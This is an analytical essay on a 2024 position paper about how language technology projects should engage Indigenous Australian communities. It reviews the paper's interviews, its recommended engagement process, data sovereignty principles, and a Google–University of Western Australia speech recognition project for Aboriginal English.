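# Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson on how language technology projects should work with Indigenous communities

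## The 2024 paper and its interviews

Natural language processing (NLP) builds computer systems that handle human language, such as translation services and speech recognisers. Most NLP research concerns a few widely spoken languages. Schwartz (2022), in *Primum Non Nocere*, searched 9,602 abstracts from the field's leading conferences and journals from 2013 to 2021 and found two that named an Indigenous language of Australia. Coverage is now widening, as large multilingual models have begun to include languages such as Māori, Navajo and Southern Quechua. A series of workshops on computing for endangered languages has also run since 2014.

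Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, ask how this growing body of work can better serve the people whose languages it handles. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view rather than presenting a new system. It is eight pages long, including references and appendix, and appeared in March 2024 as a short paper at EACL, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

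All three authors did the work at Google, one of the companies that would have to give up some control under the paper's advice to share it with communities. Courtney Heldreth worked for Google Research in the United States and Ben Hutchinson for Google Research in Australia. Ned Cooper was a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University (ANU). According to *Ned Cooper*, a profile by MINT Lab, a research group he was affiliated with, he was also a student researcher at Google who worked on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages. He had moved to computing from law. An ANU profile traces the change to 2017, when he was doing policy research for the Aboriginal Legal Service and learned that American courts were using software to predict future offending.

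The authors start from the premise, which they do not defend at length, that NLP for Indigenous languages should primarily serve Indigenous communities. This leaves room for other purposes, such as testing a method on an unfamiliar grammar or adding a language to a product, but they come second. The authors infer that projects must benefit communities and be accountable to them. They draw on Schwartz, who argues that Indigenous communities are sovereign political entities and that researchers should report to their governing bodies much as they would to a funding agency.

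Few researchers would publicly deny that their work should serve communities. Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, read the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual NLP and on languages with little data, and found that 55% gave serving communities as a goal. They also found that claims of community benefit often had weak support or none. Researchers therefore disagree less about whether to serve communities than about what counts as serving them.

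Cooper and colleagues distinguish between a project's artefacts and its process of engagement. Artefacts are what the project produces, such as datasets, models, apps, benchmark scores and publications. The process of engagement is how the project chooses its goal, forms relationships, shares control, collects data and ends. NLP researchers mostly judge one another on artefacts. Cooper and colleagues want them to judge the process as well as the artefacts, so their argument does not excuse a model that does not work.

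### Language loss in Australia

Australia's Indigenous population consists of Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders, whose home islands lie between Queensland and New Guinea. Before colonisation they spoke more than 250 languages, including over 800 dialects, according to the Productivity Commission's *Socio-economic outcome area 16* (2026), a government page that tracks a national target for these languages.

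Governments, schools and missions then set about replacing those languages with English. The historian Laura Rademaker, whose research Cooper and colleagues cite, describes in SBS's *Voices silenced* how the Commonwealth Government banned Aboriginal languages in schools, even in the playground, and required teachers in mission schools to report whether they had used any Aboriginal words and why. Many missions also kept children in dormitories, apart from the families who would have passed the languages on. But at Hermannsburg, Ernabella and Milingimbi, Aboriginal linguists and missionaries used local languages in the classroom. In 1973 the Commonwealth introduced mother-tongue teaching at selected Aboriginal schools.

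Cooper and colleagues write that the bans lasted until the mid-20th century, but that date is probably too early. Rademaker quotes a 1964 description of government policy that still looked forward to the loss of Aboriginal languages, and the Office for the Arts' *National Indigenous Languages Report*, published in 2020, says that children were punished for speaking their languages as recently as 1980. Some people whom a language project might approach today are old enough to remember this punishment.

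The authors put the number of languages still in use or under revival at just over 120, more than 90% of them endangered. That count goes back to a national survey of 2018–19. The Office for the Arts reports that the survey gathered responses on 141 language varieties and found at least 123 in use or under revival. Of these, only 12 traditional languages and two newer ones were relatively strong. The latest survey, for 2025–26, gives 177 languages in use and 45 strong ones. According to the Productivity Commission, it let communities decide in every case what counts as a separate language, so the increase does not mean that fifty languages were recovered in seven years. Ngaanyatjarra and Pitjantjatjara, whose speakers can understand each other, now count as two, where earlier surveys may have grouped them. The test of strength also changed, so the 45 strong languages cannot be compared with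 the earlier 14.

Cooper and colleagues stress that in many cases oppression endangered these languages, not a shortage of internet access, data or software. Much NLP work on small languages assumes that once the technology exists, people will use the language more. If the damage came from punishment and the separation of families, that assumption needs to be justified. There is also a practical obstacle, since many communities still struggle to get reliable and affordable internet access.

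### "Under-served" and the three decolonial questions

NLP researchers usually call a language "low-resource" when it has too little data to train and evaluate statistical models, but the term is used loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers that use that term or "under-resource", found that it can refer to four separate aspects of a language's situation. The number of speakers doesn't determine whether a language is low-resource. Cooper and colleagues point out that Latin has hardly any speakers but has enough text to support Google Translate.

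Their main objection, taken from Bird's *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), is to the attitude behind the term. Bird calls the usual approach "poverty-conscious". It treats the situation of English or Mandarin as normal, describes every other language by what it lacks, and presents technologists as rescuers. A language that people mostly speak and seldom write may already do everything its speakers need it to do. Cooper and colleagues therefore prefer "under-served", which attributes the shortfall to the technologists.

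Calling a language "under-served" instead of "low-resource" makes it natural to ask what service people want, rather than to start by collecting data. An engineer building a speech recogniser still has just as little training data. The new term also implies that some service is owed, which Bird, who doubts that every language needs the same technologies, would not accept in every case.

To explain what better service would involve, the authors draw three questions from decolonial scholarship, which studies how colonial relationships persist today and how to undo them. The first is whose interests NLP serves: research should proceed on a community's terms and produce something relevant to that community as well as to other researchers. The second is whose values NLP assumes. Researchers who assume that all communities want the same tools, or who take their measure of success from elsewhere,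 make choices by default that the community might have made differently. The third is who holds power, both between a platform and its users and between richer and poorer regions of the world.

A company could largely answer the questions about interests and values by consulting carefully, and still own everything at the end. The question about power is harder for the company because it concerns who can refuse or take something back. Cooper and colleagues connect this question with Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about them and data drawn from their languages.

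### Seventeen interviews

To learn how people handle these questions in actual projects, the authors interviewed 17 researchers between October 2022 and June 2023. All of them worked on speech and language technology in or with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander communities, either at universities or at community-based organisations. The two research questions were how technologists should work with local communities and what part the technology plays in keeping languages in use.

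The authors chose their first interviewees deliberately (purposeful sampling), writing to researchers they already knew who had published on such projects. They then asked those people to suggest others (snowball sampling), in particular community members who were researching their own languages.

The interviews were semi-structured and lasted 60 minutes each. They followed a common outline, but the authors adapted the questions to each person's published work. The authors first asked about the interviewee's background and projects, then about how the interviewee approached working with communities, and ended with open questions about what the field should pursue and avoid. Most interviews took place by video, and every interviewee received the transcript for review. The authors then carried out a thematic analysis, reading the transcripts for recurring ideas and grouping passages under them,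 once by hand and once with software.

| Characteristic | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Indigenous status | 12 non-Indigenous, 5 Aboriginal |
| Main field | 7 linguistics, 7 computing, 3 community-based research |
| Location | 4 Queensland, 4 New South Wales, 4 Victoria, 3 Northern Territory, 2 Western Australia |

None of the researchers was based in South Australia, Tasmania or the Australian Capital Territory. They may have worked with communities there, so the gap may matter less than it seems. Still, South Australia has communities such as Amata, where people use Pitjantjatjara and Yankunytjatjara with almost everyone in daily life, according to the Office for the Arts.

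### What the researchers reported

Cooper and colleagues give no counts for their findings. They write "all", "most", "many", "several" or "some", and only "all" translates into a number.

All the interviewees strongly emphasised that a project "must start with a community need", and that recognising such a need takes a long-term relationship. A need for translation, for instance, often becomes clear only after community members or researchers have observed interactions between cultures over time. Many added that a project should not start from a technology, but the interviewees also encouraged technologists to demonstrate existing tools and help communities try them on their own languages. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the demonstration comes before anyone has set the project's goal. People can hardly ask for an audio search tool if they have never seen one, and after seeing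 one, they may decide they want something else.

All the interviewees also said that researchers must make the mutual benefits of a project clear at the start. Some mentioned negotiating rights of access to the data. Several said that community work requires researchers to question social and cultural assumptions about technology that they had thought were universal, and that personal relationships make this manageable.

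Most interviewees thought that a project should have an end date, but that the relationships between researchers and communities continue past it. Several urged researchers to leave documentation in a form that the community can keep using, rather than lock data inside a single-purpose tool. "Apps and websites are disposable," said one of them, who recommended archival formats. A community that holds its recordings in an open archive can take them to another partner, which it cannot do if they are stored in an app that no one maintains.

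Interviewees gave varied answers about what to build. Most said that the communities they work with want speech and language technology mainly to pass on culture through language. Several proposed designing software for one community first, then using it as a template that others can adapt. Others saw building the technology as a benefit in itself, if community members learn to develop technology in the process.

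Several interviewees wanted tools for labelling and searching archives, especially audio recordings. An archive may hold decades of recordings, including of a community's grandparents, but they are of little use to people who cannot find the passages they need. Some interviewees asked for work that combines media, to support signed Aboriginal languages alongside text and audio.

Other interviewees stressed contact languages, also called vehicular languages. These arise or spread through contact between groups, and people use them to deal with outsiders. They named Aboriginal English, Australian Kriol and Torres Strait Creole, and noted that many communities rely on such languages to take part in the national economy and reach schools and health services. The Office for the Arts reports that in the 2016 census Kriol had 7,105 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander speakers and Torres Strait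 Creole had 6,000, more than any single traditional language. Speakers of these newer languages are still easy to overlook, and officials have sometimes recorded them as English speakers.

The same person may use a tool for contact languages at the clinic and a tool for passing on culture at home with a grandchild. But the two tools need different data and different partners, and a small project seldom has the resources for both. Starting from a community need does not settle which tool to build first when people in the community want different things.

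### Weighing the evidence

The authors acknowledge the weaknesses of their sample. Their interviewees were researchers, most of them non-Indigenous, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, although Torres Strait Creole is among the languages that interviewees recommended. The authors recruited first from their own networks and then through recommendations, which tends to reach people who already think alike. The interviewees' unanimity about community need therefore deserves somewhat less weight. The authors were unlikely to reach someone who had built a useful tool from public recordings without much consultation and saw nothing wrong with that.

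Cooper and colleagues reply that they set out to understand researchers' strategies and difficulties, and that researchers are the right people to ask about these. This is a good reply for half of the findings, since someone who has spent years on such projects can say first-hand how a partnership started, what strained it and what happened to the data afterwards. It does not cover the finding that communities chiefly want to pass on their culture, because there the researchers are reporting what other people want. Twelve of the 17 researchers are non-Indigenous, and Cooper and colleagues concede that they have limited insight into community perspectives.

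Recruiting more Aboriginal researchers would have helped only partly. As Ousidhoum and colleagues observe, an author does not represent a community just by belonging to it, since people who share a language differ in age, schooling, location and access to technology. The 2024 paper also does not separate the answers of the five Aboriginal interviewees from those of the other 12, so readers cannot tell whether the two groups differed.

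Asking communities directly is possible, at least on other subjects. Brennan (2026), in *New data tracks strength and revival of First Nations languages*, reports that 92% of the languages in the latest national language survey had a community-led response, up from 26% in the previous survey, which was the source of the paper's figure of just over 120. More than 150 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander representatives, including Elders, interpreters and sign language users, helped to design the latest survey. It had far more institutional backing than three authors writing a short paper, and it measured the state of languages, not opinions about software.

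Whether 17 interviews are enough depends on their purpose. In *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues (2018) summarise several attempts to find saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. One analysis of 60 interviews with fairly similar people reached it by the twelfth. Another identified all its issues after nine interviews but needed 16 to 24 to understand them fully. Research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40.

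By those standards, 17 interviewees is a reasonable number for finding the main concerns of a professional group as small as Australian researchers in this field. It is too few to compare regions, or to compare linguists with computer scientists. Because the authors did not choose the interviewees at random, readers cannot assume that what most of them said is true of most researchers in the field, let alone most communities.

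The study is also limited by its kind of evidence, which a larger sample would not have changed. The interviews record what experienced people believe makes a project go well. Cooper and colleagues did not compare projects that followed the advice with projects that ignored it, or ask community members afterwards which projects had helped them. Their recommended practices are therefore an informed proposal, and they present them as one, for researchers in other regions to test and build on.

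## The recommended process, step by step

Cooper and colleagues recommend a six-step engagement process. They describe it as a cycle, so a finished project should lead back to a conversation about what the community wants next. Some steps come from the interviews and some from earlier literature, while the step on representative bodies rests on the authors' own judgement. They offer the process to help manage the tension between partner communities, who want work that is relevant to them, and researchers, who want methods that scale across many languages, but they do not expect to resolve it.

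### Seeking out community needs

Researchers begin by asking a community about its goals for its language and checking that the project serves those goals. They can open the conversation by demonstrating existing technology at a community event, such as the PULiiMA Indigenous Languages and Technology Conference, and asking how people might adapt it. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson warn that if the community's only role is to collect data for products and services, the project may leave the community with less say than before.

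This is the best supported of the six steps. Every interviewee insisted on it, and Liu, Richardson and colleagues had already urged developers, in *Not always about you* (2022), to consult speech communities and fit the technology into the communities' existing work.

A project by IBM Research and the University of São Paulo shows roughly how long the step can take. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages*, report that they began contacting Indigenous groups in Brazil in 2022. After a series of meetings, the Tenondé Porã community on the outskirts of São Paulo invited them in 2023 to explore writing assistants with its high school students. The community's main language is Guarani Mbya, which has about 6,000 speakers in Brazil. The invitation matters because the community could have chosen not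 to make it. But the researchers made the first approach, and people who have just met a team of language engineers, or seen a demonstration at a conference, are likely to ask for something that language engineers can build.

A team can also mistake willingness to take part for agreement with its goal. Bird, in *Reflections on the Design of Indigenous PhD Projects*, describes two projects in Australia that set out to support text entry and transcription. The local participants cared little about producing text. They wanted to teach the newcomer local ways of life and pass on knowledge to children. Writing helped with the children when someone noted down just enough to prompt a spoken retelling. Hours of transcribed speech would have been a poor measure of whether the community shared the researchers' goal. A team may have misread the need if people keep coming to the sessions but never use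 what the sessions produce.

### Engaging representative bodies

Cooper and colleagues next advise researchers to work through a community's representative bodies as well as personal relationships. They think this helps balance power, presumably because an organisation can bargain with a university or company more easily than one person can. These bodies also already have relationships in the community, so researchers can earn trust faster.

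Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson cite no earlier work for this step, and the interview findings they report do not mention representative bodies. Schwartz's argument that researchers should report to Indigenous governing bodies also supports this step, but it is based on sovereignty rather than speed.

Choosing the right body can be difficult. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, distinguish Indigenous nations, which hold sovereign rights, from Indigenous organisations such as health services, non-profits and businesses, which do not. A health service may know every family in a town and still have no authority over recordings of their language. Some groups of speakers have no obvious body. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, guidelines written mainly with Arabic dialects in mind, notes that some dialects have advocacy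 groups, but that researchers must find representative speakers through fieldwork for others. Speakers of a contact language such as Kriol, who live in many separate communities, may be in the same position.

An organisation's approval may also settle less than researchers hope. Bird found that projects in Cameroon, Papua New Guinea and Brazil could usually go ahead if community leaders agreed and suitable language workers were given paid work. In many Indigenous Australian settings this was not enough, and researchers or their supervisors needed relationships with community members before the project began and had to maintain them after it ended. Bird estimates that building those relationships, agreeing on governance and getting ethics approval add at least a year to an office-based PhD, so the promise of faster trust looks optimistic, at least in Australia. The step has failed if an organisation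 has signed the agreement but the people in the recordings cannot say what the project is for.

### Negotiating control

At the start of a project, researchers should set aside time to examine who holds power in it. Researchers and community members often make decisions and communicate differently, so they need to agree on protocols. The researchers then share power by recognising that the community owns or co-owns what the data collection yields, including datasets and other intellectual property, and by publishing jointly with community members.

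Most of this comes from earlier literature. For co-ownership, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson cite *True Tracks*, a 2021 book by the lawyer Terri Janke on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. The interviews support a narrower point, made by only some interviewees, that the parties should negotiate rights to access the data.

A community with access to its recordings can listen to them, but it needs ownership, or a contract that gives it similar rights, to stop someone else from using them. This step goes wrong when a project grants access and calls it shared control. Anyone reviewing the agreement can check for this in the clause on who may license the data to a third party.

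### Three statements on data sovereignty

This step draws on three statements on Indigenous data sovereignty. The earliest is the *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter*, which Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori researchers and practitioners in New Zealand, approved in April 2016. Data usually falls under the laws of the country that stores it, so moving Māori recordings to a server overseas can put them under foreign law. The network was responding partly to this problem. It holds that Māori data should be subject to Māori governance, and it wants to identify guardians for the data who answer to the communities they serve.

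The Australian statement came out of a June 2018 summit in Canberra of more than 40 Indigenous delegates from every state and territory. Maiam nayri Wingara, an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander data sovereignty collective, was one of the two organisers. In Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018), the delegates claimed the right to control the whole data ecosystem, from the creation of data to its infrastructure, and to opt out of data processes that conflict with their principles.

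Carroll and colleagues trace the international CARE principles (Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility, Ethics) to a 2018 workshop in Gaborone, Botswana. Its participants wanted a complement to the FAIR principles, which scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE extends FAIR's focus beyond the data itself to the people the data is about and the purpose for which others use it.

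Cooper and colleagues compared the three statements and found four common themes:

| Theme | What it requires of researchers |
|---|---|
| Respect | Accept that communities may hold different values about data and technology, and listen to them |
| Relationships | Cooperate, and build long-term relationships |
| Shared control | Support communities' control of data, including guardianship under traditional protocols |
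| Benefits | Distribute benefits fairly, and give evidence of them for individuals and for the group |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the statements are not independent. Carroll and colleagues list the Australian communique and a later set of Māori principles among the documents that contributed to CARE. The label "shared control" also understates the original statements. The Canberra delegates claimed control, and the Māori network wants Māori governance. Either might choose to share control with a university, but the choice would be theirs. None of the four themes covers the right to stay out.

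An outside team cannot exercise sovereignty on a community's behalf. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the Human Rights Council, states that only Indigenous peoples can realise sovereignty, but that universities and companies can also adopt Indigenous data governance. Under the rules of such governance, Indigenous people decide what data others collect, and how and why those others use it.

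Where a community already has such rules, they come first. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which publishes CARE, describes it as a minimum standard in *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) and asks users to put local frameworks ahead of it. A team that cites CARE without asking whether its partner has its own protocol has therefore misapplied CARE.

### Individual and collective consent

Cooper and colleagues do not discuss community consent separately. They use the word "consent" only for the form that interviewees completed. Their agreed protocols, access rights and ownership could serve much of the same purpose. But a protocol governs how two parties work together once they have decided to, and consent also covers whether the project happens at all.

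The usual standard in Indigenous rights is free, prior and informed consent, which means that people decide without pressure, before the work starts and knowing what it involves, and that they can refuse. Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) applies this standard to the use of data as well as its collection. This matters for language technology because recordings are easy to reuse. An engineer could use a recording made for a dictionary to build a commercial voice assistant, even though the speaker agreed only to the dictionary.

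Several groups have recently called for more control over such later uses. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples says that governance should cover the reuse and return of data, and argues that Indigenous sovereignty must extend to AI models as well. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wants CARE to apply to data that researchers collected in the past. *Indigenous Peoples’ Rights in Data* (2023) includes rights to refuse certain uses and to reclaim data and the outputs made from it. In a July 2026 statement on artificial intelligence published by the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (AIPP, 2026), Indigenous representatives called on companies to prevent the use and commercialisation of Indigenous languages without collective consent.

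Withdrawal is probably the hardest of these demands to meet. A team can delete a recording from an archive in minutes, but this doesn't change a model already trained on the recording, and the team cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. An agreement that promises withdrawal therefore has to specify what the team will do when a recording is withdrawn, such as leaving it out when they next train the model, or retiring the model.

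Pinhanez and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not releasing their data or models publicly, even to other AI researchers. They test or deploy prototypes only with the community's express authorisation, because a prototype may produce offensive language. These restrictions protect a community more from outsiders than from the project's own partners.

Consent also has to come from the right people. Individual speakers decide whether to be recorded, while the community decides on anything that belongs to the group, such as a restricted story, and arguably on a speech system that will represent everyone who speaks the language. Neither can consent on the other's behalf. Te Mana Raraunga holds that collective Māori rights will prevail over individual rights in some contexts. That could be hard on a speaker who wants to publish her own recordings against the group's wishes, so it is better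 to agree on how to handle such cases before recording starts.

In *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, the law firm Terri Janke and Company advises using agreements to obtain free, prior and informed consent for the use of data. The UN Expert Mechanism points out that many states have yet to put such consent into national law. In those states, a contract may be the only thing a community can enforce.

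### Collecting and storing data

If a project needs new data, Cooper and colleagues want the data collection itself to benefit the community. Community members might learn how language technology works while they record or label speech, and the project should produce something they can use as well as files for engineers. This builds on a point some interviewees made about training.

The Tenondé Porã project is one example of such learning. In weekly two-hour workshops, students tried out prototypes and discussed how to change them. The work led to an early writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, with simple dictionaries, word prediction and basic translation. The translator was trained on dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales, so the students helped shape the tool more than they supplied data for it.

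Bird says that if people offer plant names because they want the researcher to learn them, the researcher should seriously try to memorise them, not just record them. Once people see that the researcher is serious, they may also share the practices and stories that belong to the plants.

Training can easily end up only teaching people to label data for someone else. A simple way to check is to see whether, some months after the project, anyone in the community can use the recordings or correct the tool without calling the research team.

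The advice on storage is that community partners should still be able to access the data after the project ends. This reflects the views of the interviewees who preferred archives to apps. Partners can lose access if, for example, the only person who knew the password leaves.

A community that can access its data may still have no say in who else can. If an archive is open to everyone, a company can get speech from it to train a model. Te Mana Raraunga holds that Māori should decide which Māori data is open and which is restricted, and that the data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. The network also asks for metadata on where data came from, why it was collected and who took part. Without that record, an archivist twenty years later cannot tell what the speakers agreed to. Zaghouani recommends tiered access, in which different users get different permissions, for data that is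 culturally sensitive or could put people at risk.

### Scaling with a digital shell

Cooper and colleagues adopted several interviewees' idea of a digital shell to combine local work with wider use. A team builds software with one or two communities, then offers it to others as a template to adapt. One of their two examples is Elpis, speech recognition software for language documentation that Ben Foley and colleagues presented in 2018. In its original version, the user supplies recordings, their transcripts and a table that matches letters to sounds. Elpis uses these to train a recogniser, which drafts transcripts of further recordings for a person to correct. People can reuse the software for other languages, while the recordings and transcripts can stay with those who made them.

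Elpis fits the definition only loosely, because its developers built it for endangered languages in general and did not tailor it to one community first. The other example, by Mark Richards and colleagues (2019), deals with community use of archival audio to create learning resources for a single language, Mangarrayi, from the Northern Territory.

A shell carries assumptions from the place where it was first developed. Elpis needs transcripts to learn from, so it is of little use to people who do not write their language and do not want to start. If a second community can change the words on the screen but not what the tool does, the team is again starting from a technology.

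Developers also need to keep the shell separate from any model they have trained. If they save time on a second language by starting from a recogniser trained on the first community's recordings, they are putting those recordings to a new use, and the first community should have a say in it. Pinhanez and colleagues present their method for making spell-checkers and word predictors as one that others can replicate, but they keep the models private, so researchers can share the technique without passing on the data.

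### Engagement as a reviewing criterion

Cooper and colleagues also propose that reviewers treat the process of engagement as a core criterion for papers on Indigenous languages, and that the field foster forums where Indigenous people can tell NLP researchers what they need. They object to using accuracy benchmarks as a proxy for usefulness to communities. None of the reported interview findings concerns peer review, so the proposal about reviewing is their own, although Schwartz had already asked computational linguists to adopt ethical obligations from Indigenous studies.

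Accuracy scores miss a good deal. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) criticise word error rate, the standard measure for speech recognisers. It is the number of word errors divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Every error counts the same, whether it drops a filler word or changes a patient's account of her symptoms. The measure also assumes there is one correct transcript, which is a poor assumption for a language without a standard spelling. Cunningham and colleagues want community members to help judge which errors matter. That would help reviewers assess the recogniser, but it wouldn't show whether the community had wanted one.

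To judge that, a reviewer would need a few facts that authors can state briefly, such as who proposed the goal, who consented and on whose behalf, who owns the dataset, and what happens if the community withdraws. But reviewers see only what authors write, and authors could learn to write persuasively about engagement as easily as they make the weakly supported claims of benefit that Ousidhoum and colleagues found. A statement from the community would be better evidence, though it would be awkward under anonymous review because the name of a small community can reveal who the researchers are.

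The criterion would also favour teams that can spend the extra year Bird describes, and it would not apply to a company that builds a product without publishing a paper. But it could weaken one incentive to release data and models. NLP researchers commonly release theirs so that others can check and reuse them, and reviewers may mark down a paper that withholds them. If reviewers counted engagement, a team in the position of Pinhanez and colleagues could present withholding its data and models as a commitment to the community, and reviewers would have a reason to give credit for it.

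## The process in practice: speech recognition for Aboriginal English

Ben Hutchinson and Ned Cooper, who wrote the 2024 paper with Heldreth, have also described a project that readers can compare with its advice. Aboriginal English Voices is a partnership between Google and the University of Western Australia (UWA). It aims to improve automated speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text, for people who speak Aboriginal English. In *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues explain how the partners designed the project. They presented the paper in June 2025 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

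The other two authors, Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard, direct the project at UWA. Rodríguez Louro is a linguist. Collard is a scholar from the Nyungar people of southwest Western Australia, and her first language is Aboriginal English. The paper is therefore an insiders' account, and no outsider has published an evaluation of the project.

### A variety of English that software misses

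About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak Aboriginal English. It developed from a pidgin that arose through forced contact with British settlers and spread from the Sydney area. The same pidgin gave rise to Kriol in the north. Speakers may drop or add an "h", say "aks" for "ask", and follow the subject of a sentence with a pronoun, as in "My niece, she did it." They also use words from older languages, such as "dardy", which comes from Nyungar and means good or good-looking. Linguists disagree about whether Aboriginal English is one variety or several. Its "lighter" forms resemble mainstream Australian English, but people who speak only standard English can't understand most of the "heavier" ones.

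Hutchinson and colleagues see four uses for better recognition: dictating messages, reading voicemail as text, captioning videos, and talking to machines, including the automated phone lines of banks and government agencies. The phone lines come closest to why interviewees for the 2024 paper favoured supporting contact languages, which was to give people access to services and the economy. Recognition errors can also hurt people. In earlier research that the FAccT paper cites, speakers of mainstream varieties tended to blame the machine when it got their words wrong, while speakers of stigmatised varieties sometimes blamed themselves.

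### The agreement of November 2023

Google and UWA signed their research agreement in November 2023, five months after the last interviews for the 2024 paper and four months before the paper was published. The partners could not have been following the process it describes, although Hutchinson already knew what the interviewees had said.

Google funded the project and set its goal of improving ASR for Indigenous people in Australia. Under the 2024 advice, the researchers would have asked communities about their goals first. There was little evidence of need when the partners signed. Some interviewees for the 2024 paper had named Aboriginal English as important, but they were researchers, and the paper does not report that they asked for a speech recogniser. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite a survey of six creole-speaking communities, whose desire for language technology varied. They concede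 that little research exists on what speakers of Aboriginal English need, and ask whether some would prefer to switch to standard English with a machine if that were faster. Fifteen months after the signing, *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology* (Hutchinson, 2025) still listed speakers' experiences and wishes among the open research questions.

The goal did have Aboriginal support. Collard had long argued for wider use of Aboriginal English in education and public health. "I want to give my mob the choice, the option to use technology," she told the news agency AAP (Dudley-Nicholson, *Google, researchers team to teach AI Aboriginal English*). The team also approached Aboriginal scholars for advice before it had secured funding. But a company had chosen the goal they were responding to. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented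 Indigenous people from having full control over the project's goals, and that the project "was not driven by or from the community". Given the same budget, a community might have chosen speech recognition anyway, or it might have paid for more health videos in Aboriginal English, like those Collard and Rodríguez Louro had already made with the Heart Foundation.

The choice of partner fits the 2024 advice much better. Google looked for linguists who already had ties to Aboriginal communities, which it thought preferable to building ties from scratch. Rodríguez Louro and Collard have worked together since 2018 and message each other daily.

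The partners also set up an Indigenous Advisory Committee, which meets online every quarter. Its members include Clint Bracknell, a Nyungar professor of music, and Sharon Davis, an education leader from the Bardi and Kija peoples. The committee has discussed how to collect recordings safely, how to share them, and how to make sure most research assistants are Indigenous.

This is not quite the representative body that Cooper and colleagues had in mind, because the researchers invited the advisers for their expertise and the speakers did not choose them. Bracknell and Davis both hold positions at the University of Western Australia, which owns the recordings, according to *The Language Lab*, the university's page about Rodríguez Louro's research group. No single organisation could speak for everyone who uses Aboriginal English, but regional ones exist. In the Pilbara, one of the project's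 regions, the research group has an agreement with the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura Aboriginal Corporation for other research on local languages.

Accounts of the committee's power differ. Hutchinson and colleagues say it gives critical feedback. According to the University of Western Australia's *First Nations people to benefit from inclusive technology partnership* (2025), the committee oversees the project, and Dudley-Nicholson reports that it will vet the recordings before Google receives them. If the committee can withhold recordings, it has a check on Google that it would not have if it could only comment. None of these accounts explains what happens when the committee objects.

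The UWA researchers, including Collard, also negotiated a clause on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), an Australian term for Indigenous peoples' rights in their heritage, knowledge and cultural expression. In it, Google and UWA acknowledge that Australian protocols "may be relevant" to ICIP in the research, and commit to agreeing during the research on how far those protocols should apply. The clause gives one example, a set of 2019 protocols for using ICIP in the arts.

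This gives UWA grounds to raise the subject with Google, but it leaves the main question for later. The clause has no fallback if the two sides fail to agree, and a community organisation that is not a party to the contract would probably struggle to enforce it. Cooper and colleagues advise developing agreed protocols at the start of a project, when a partner can still withdraw easily.

### Owning the recordings and the models

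Google and UWA announced the project in February 2025. Google provides funding and infrastructure, and evaluates and improves its recognisers. UWA recruits and interviews speakers, leads the data collection and maintains the repository. UWA owns the dataset and controls its licensing, and Google gets a licence to use the data commercially. Google will also own any speech recognition models it develops with the recordings.

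Hutchinson and colleagues say the project protects Indigenous data sovereignty in part by not giving Google ownership of the recordings. This does limit what Google can do with them. But the 2024 paper urged researchers to recognise Indigenous ownership or co-ownership, and UWA is not an Indigenous organisation. The team says it is pursuing rules that would let Indigenous people decide how others use the recordings in future. Such rules could bind later users of the dataset, but whether they could also restrict Google depends on its licence terms, which the partners have not described in detail.

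The team expects to make the dataset open access, subject to further advice from the committee. An Aboriginal organisation, or any other company, could then build its own recogniser without asking Google. UWA would lose much of its power as steward because it could no longer decide case by case who may use the recordings.

### Why the project gave up unstructured yarning

Yarning is an Indigenous form of group conversation and storytelling that researchers also use to collect speech. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work by Rodríguez Louro and Collard in praising yarning as a method that can make research worthwhile for communities. But those two decided against unstructured yarning for the Google project.

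In an unstructured session, an Aboriginal fieldworker leads the conversation without preset questions. This suits many speakers, because direct questions can seem awkward or offensive. People may also answer "yes" to a question from a non-Indigenous person without fully understanding it, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. In an earlier draft of their paper, Hutchinson and colleagues say that people feel less self-conscious in a group than alone with a researcher.

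But people who talk freely also tell painful stories. In the earlier research, speakers talked about dispossession, trauma and suicide, and the researchers protected those recordings by closing the archive to outsiders. They could not do the same with recordings intended for Google and possibly for open release. Yarning was no longer safe once a large technology company, rather than a small research team, was to receive the recordings, so researchers need to decide who will receive them before choosing how to make them. The 2024 paper recommends yarning without discussing this problem.

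For the Google project, Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned firm in Canberra, designed pictures to start conversations on seven everyday topics, such as fishing, food, sport, cars and visiting family. Speakers are paid and can record at home, which the team considers more comfortable than visiting a university or corporate office. Before the data is shared, Indigenous research assistants led by Collard screen the audio and transcripts and erase culturally unsafe material, such as traditional knowledge or stories of loss.

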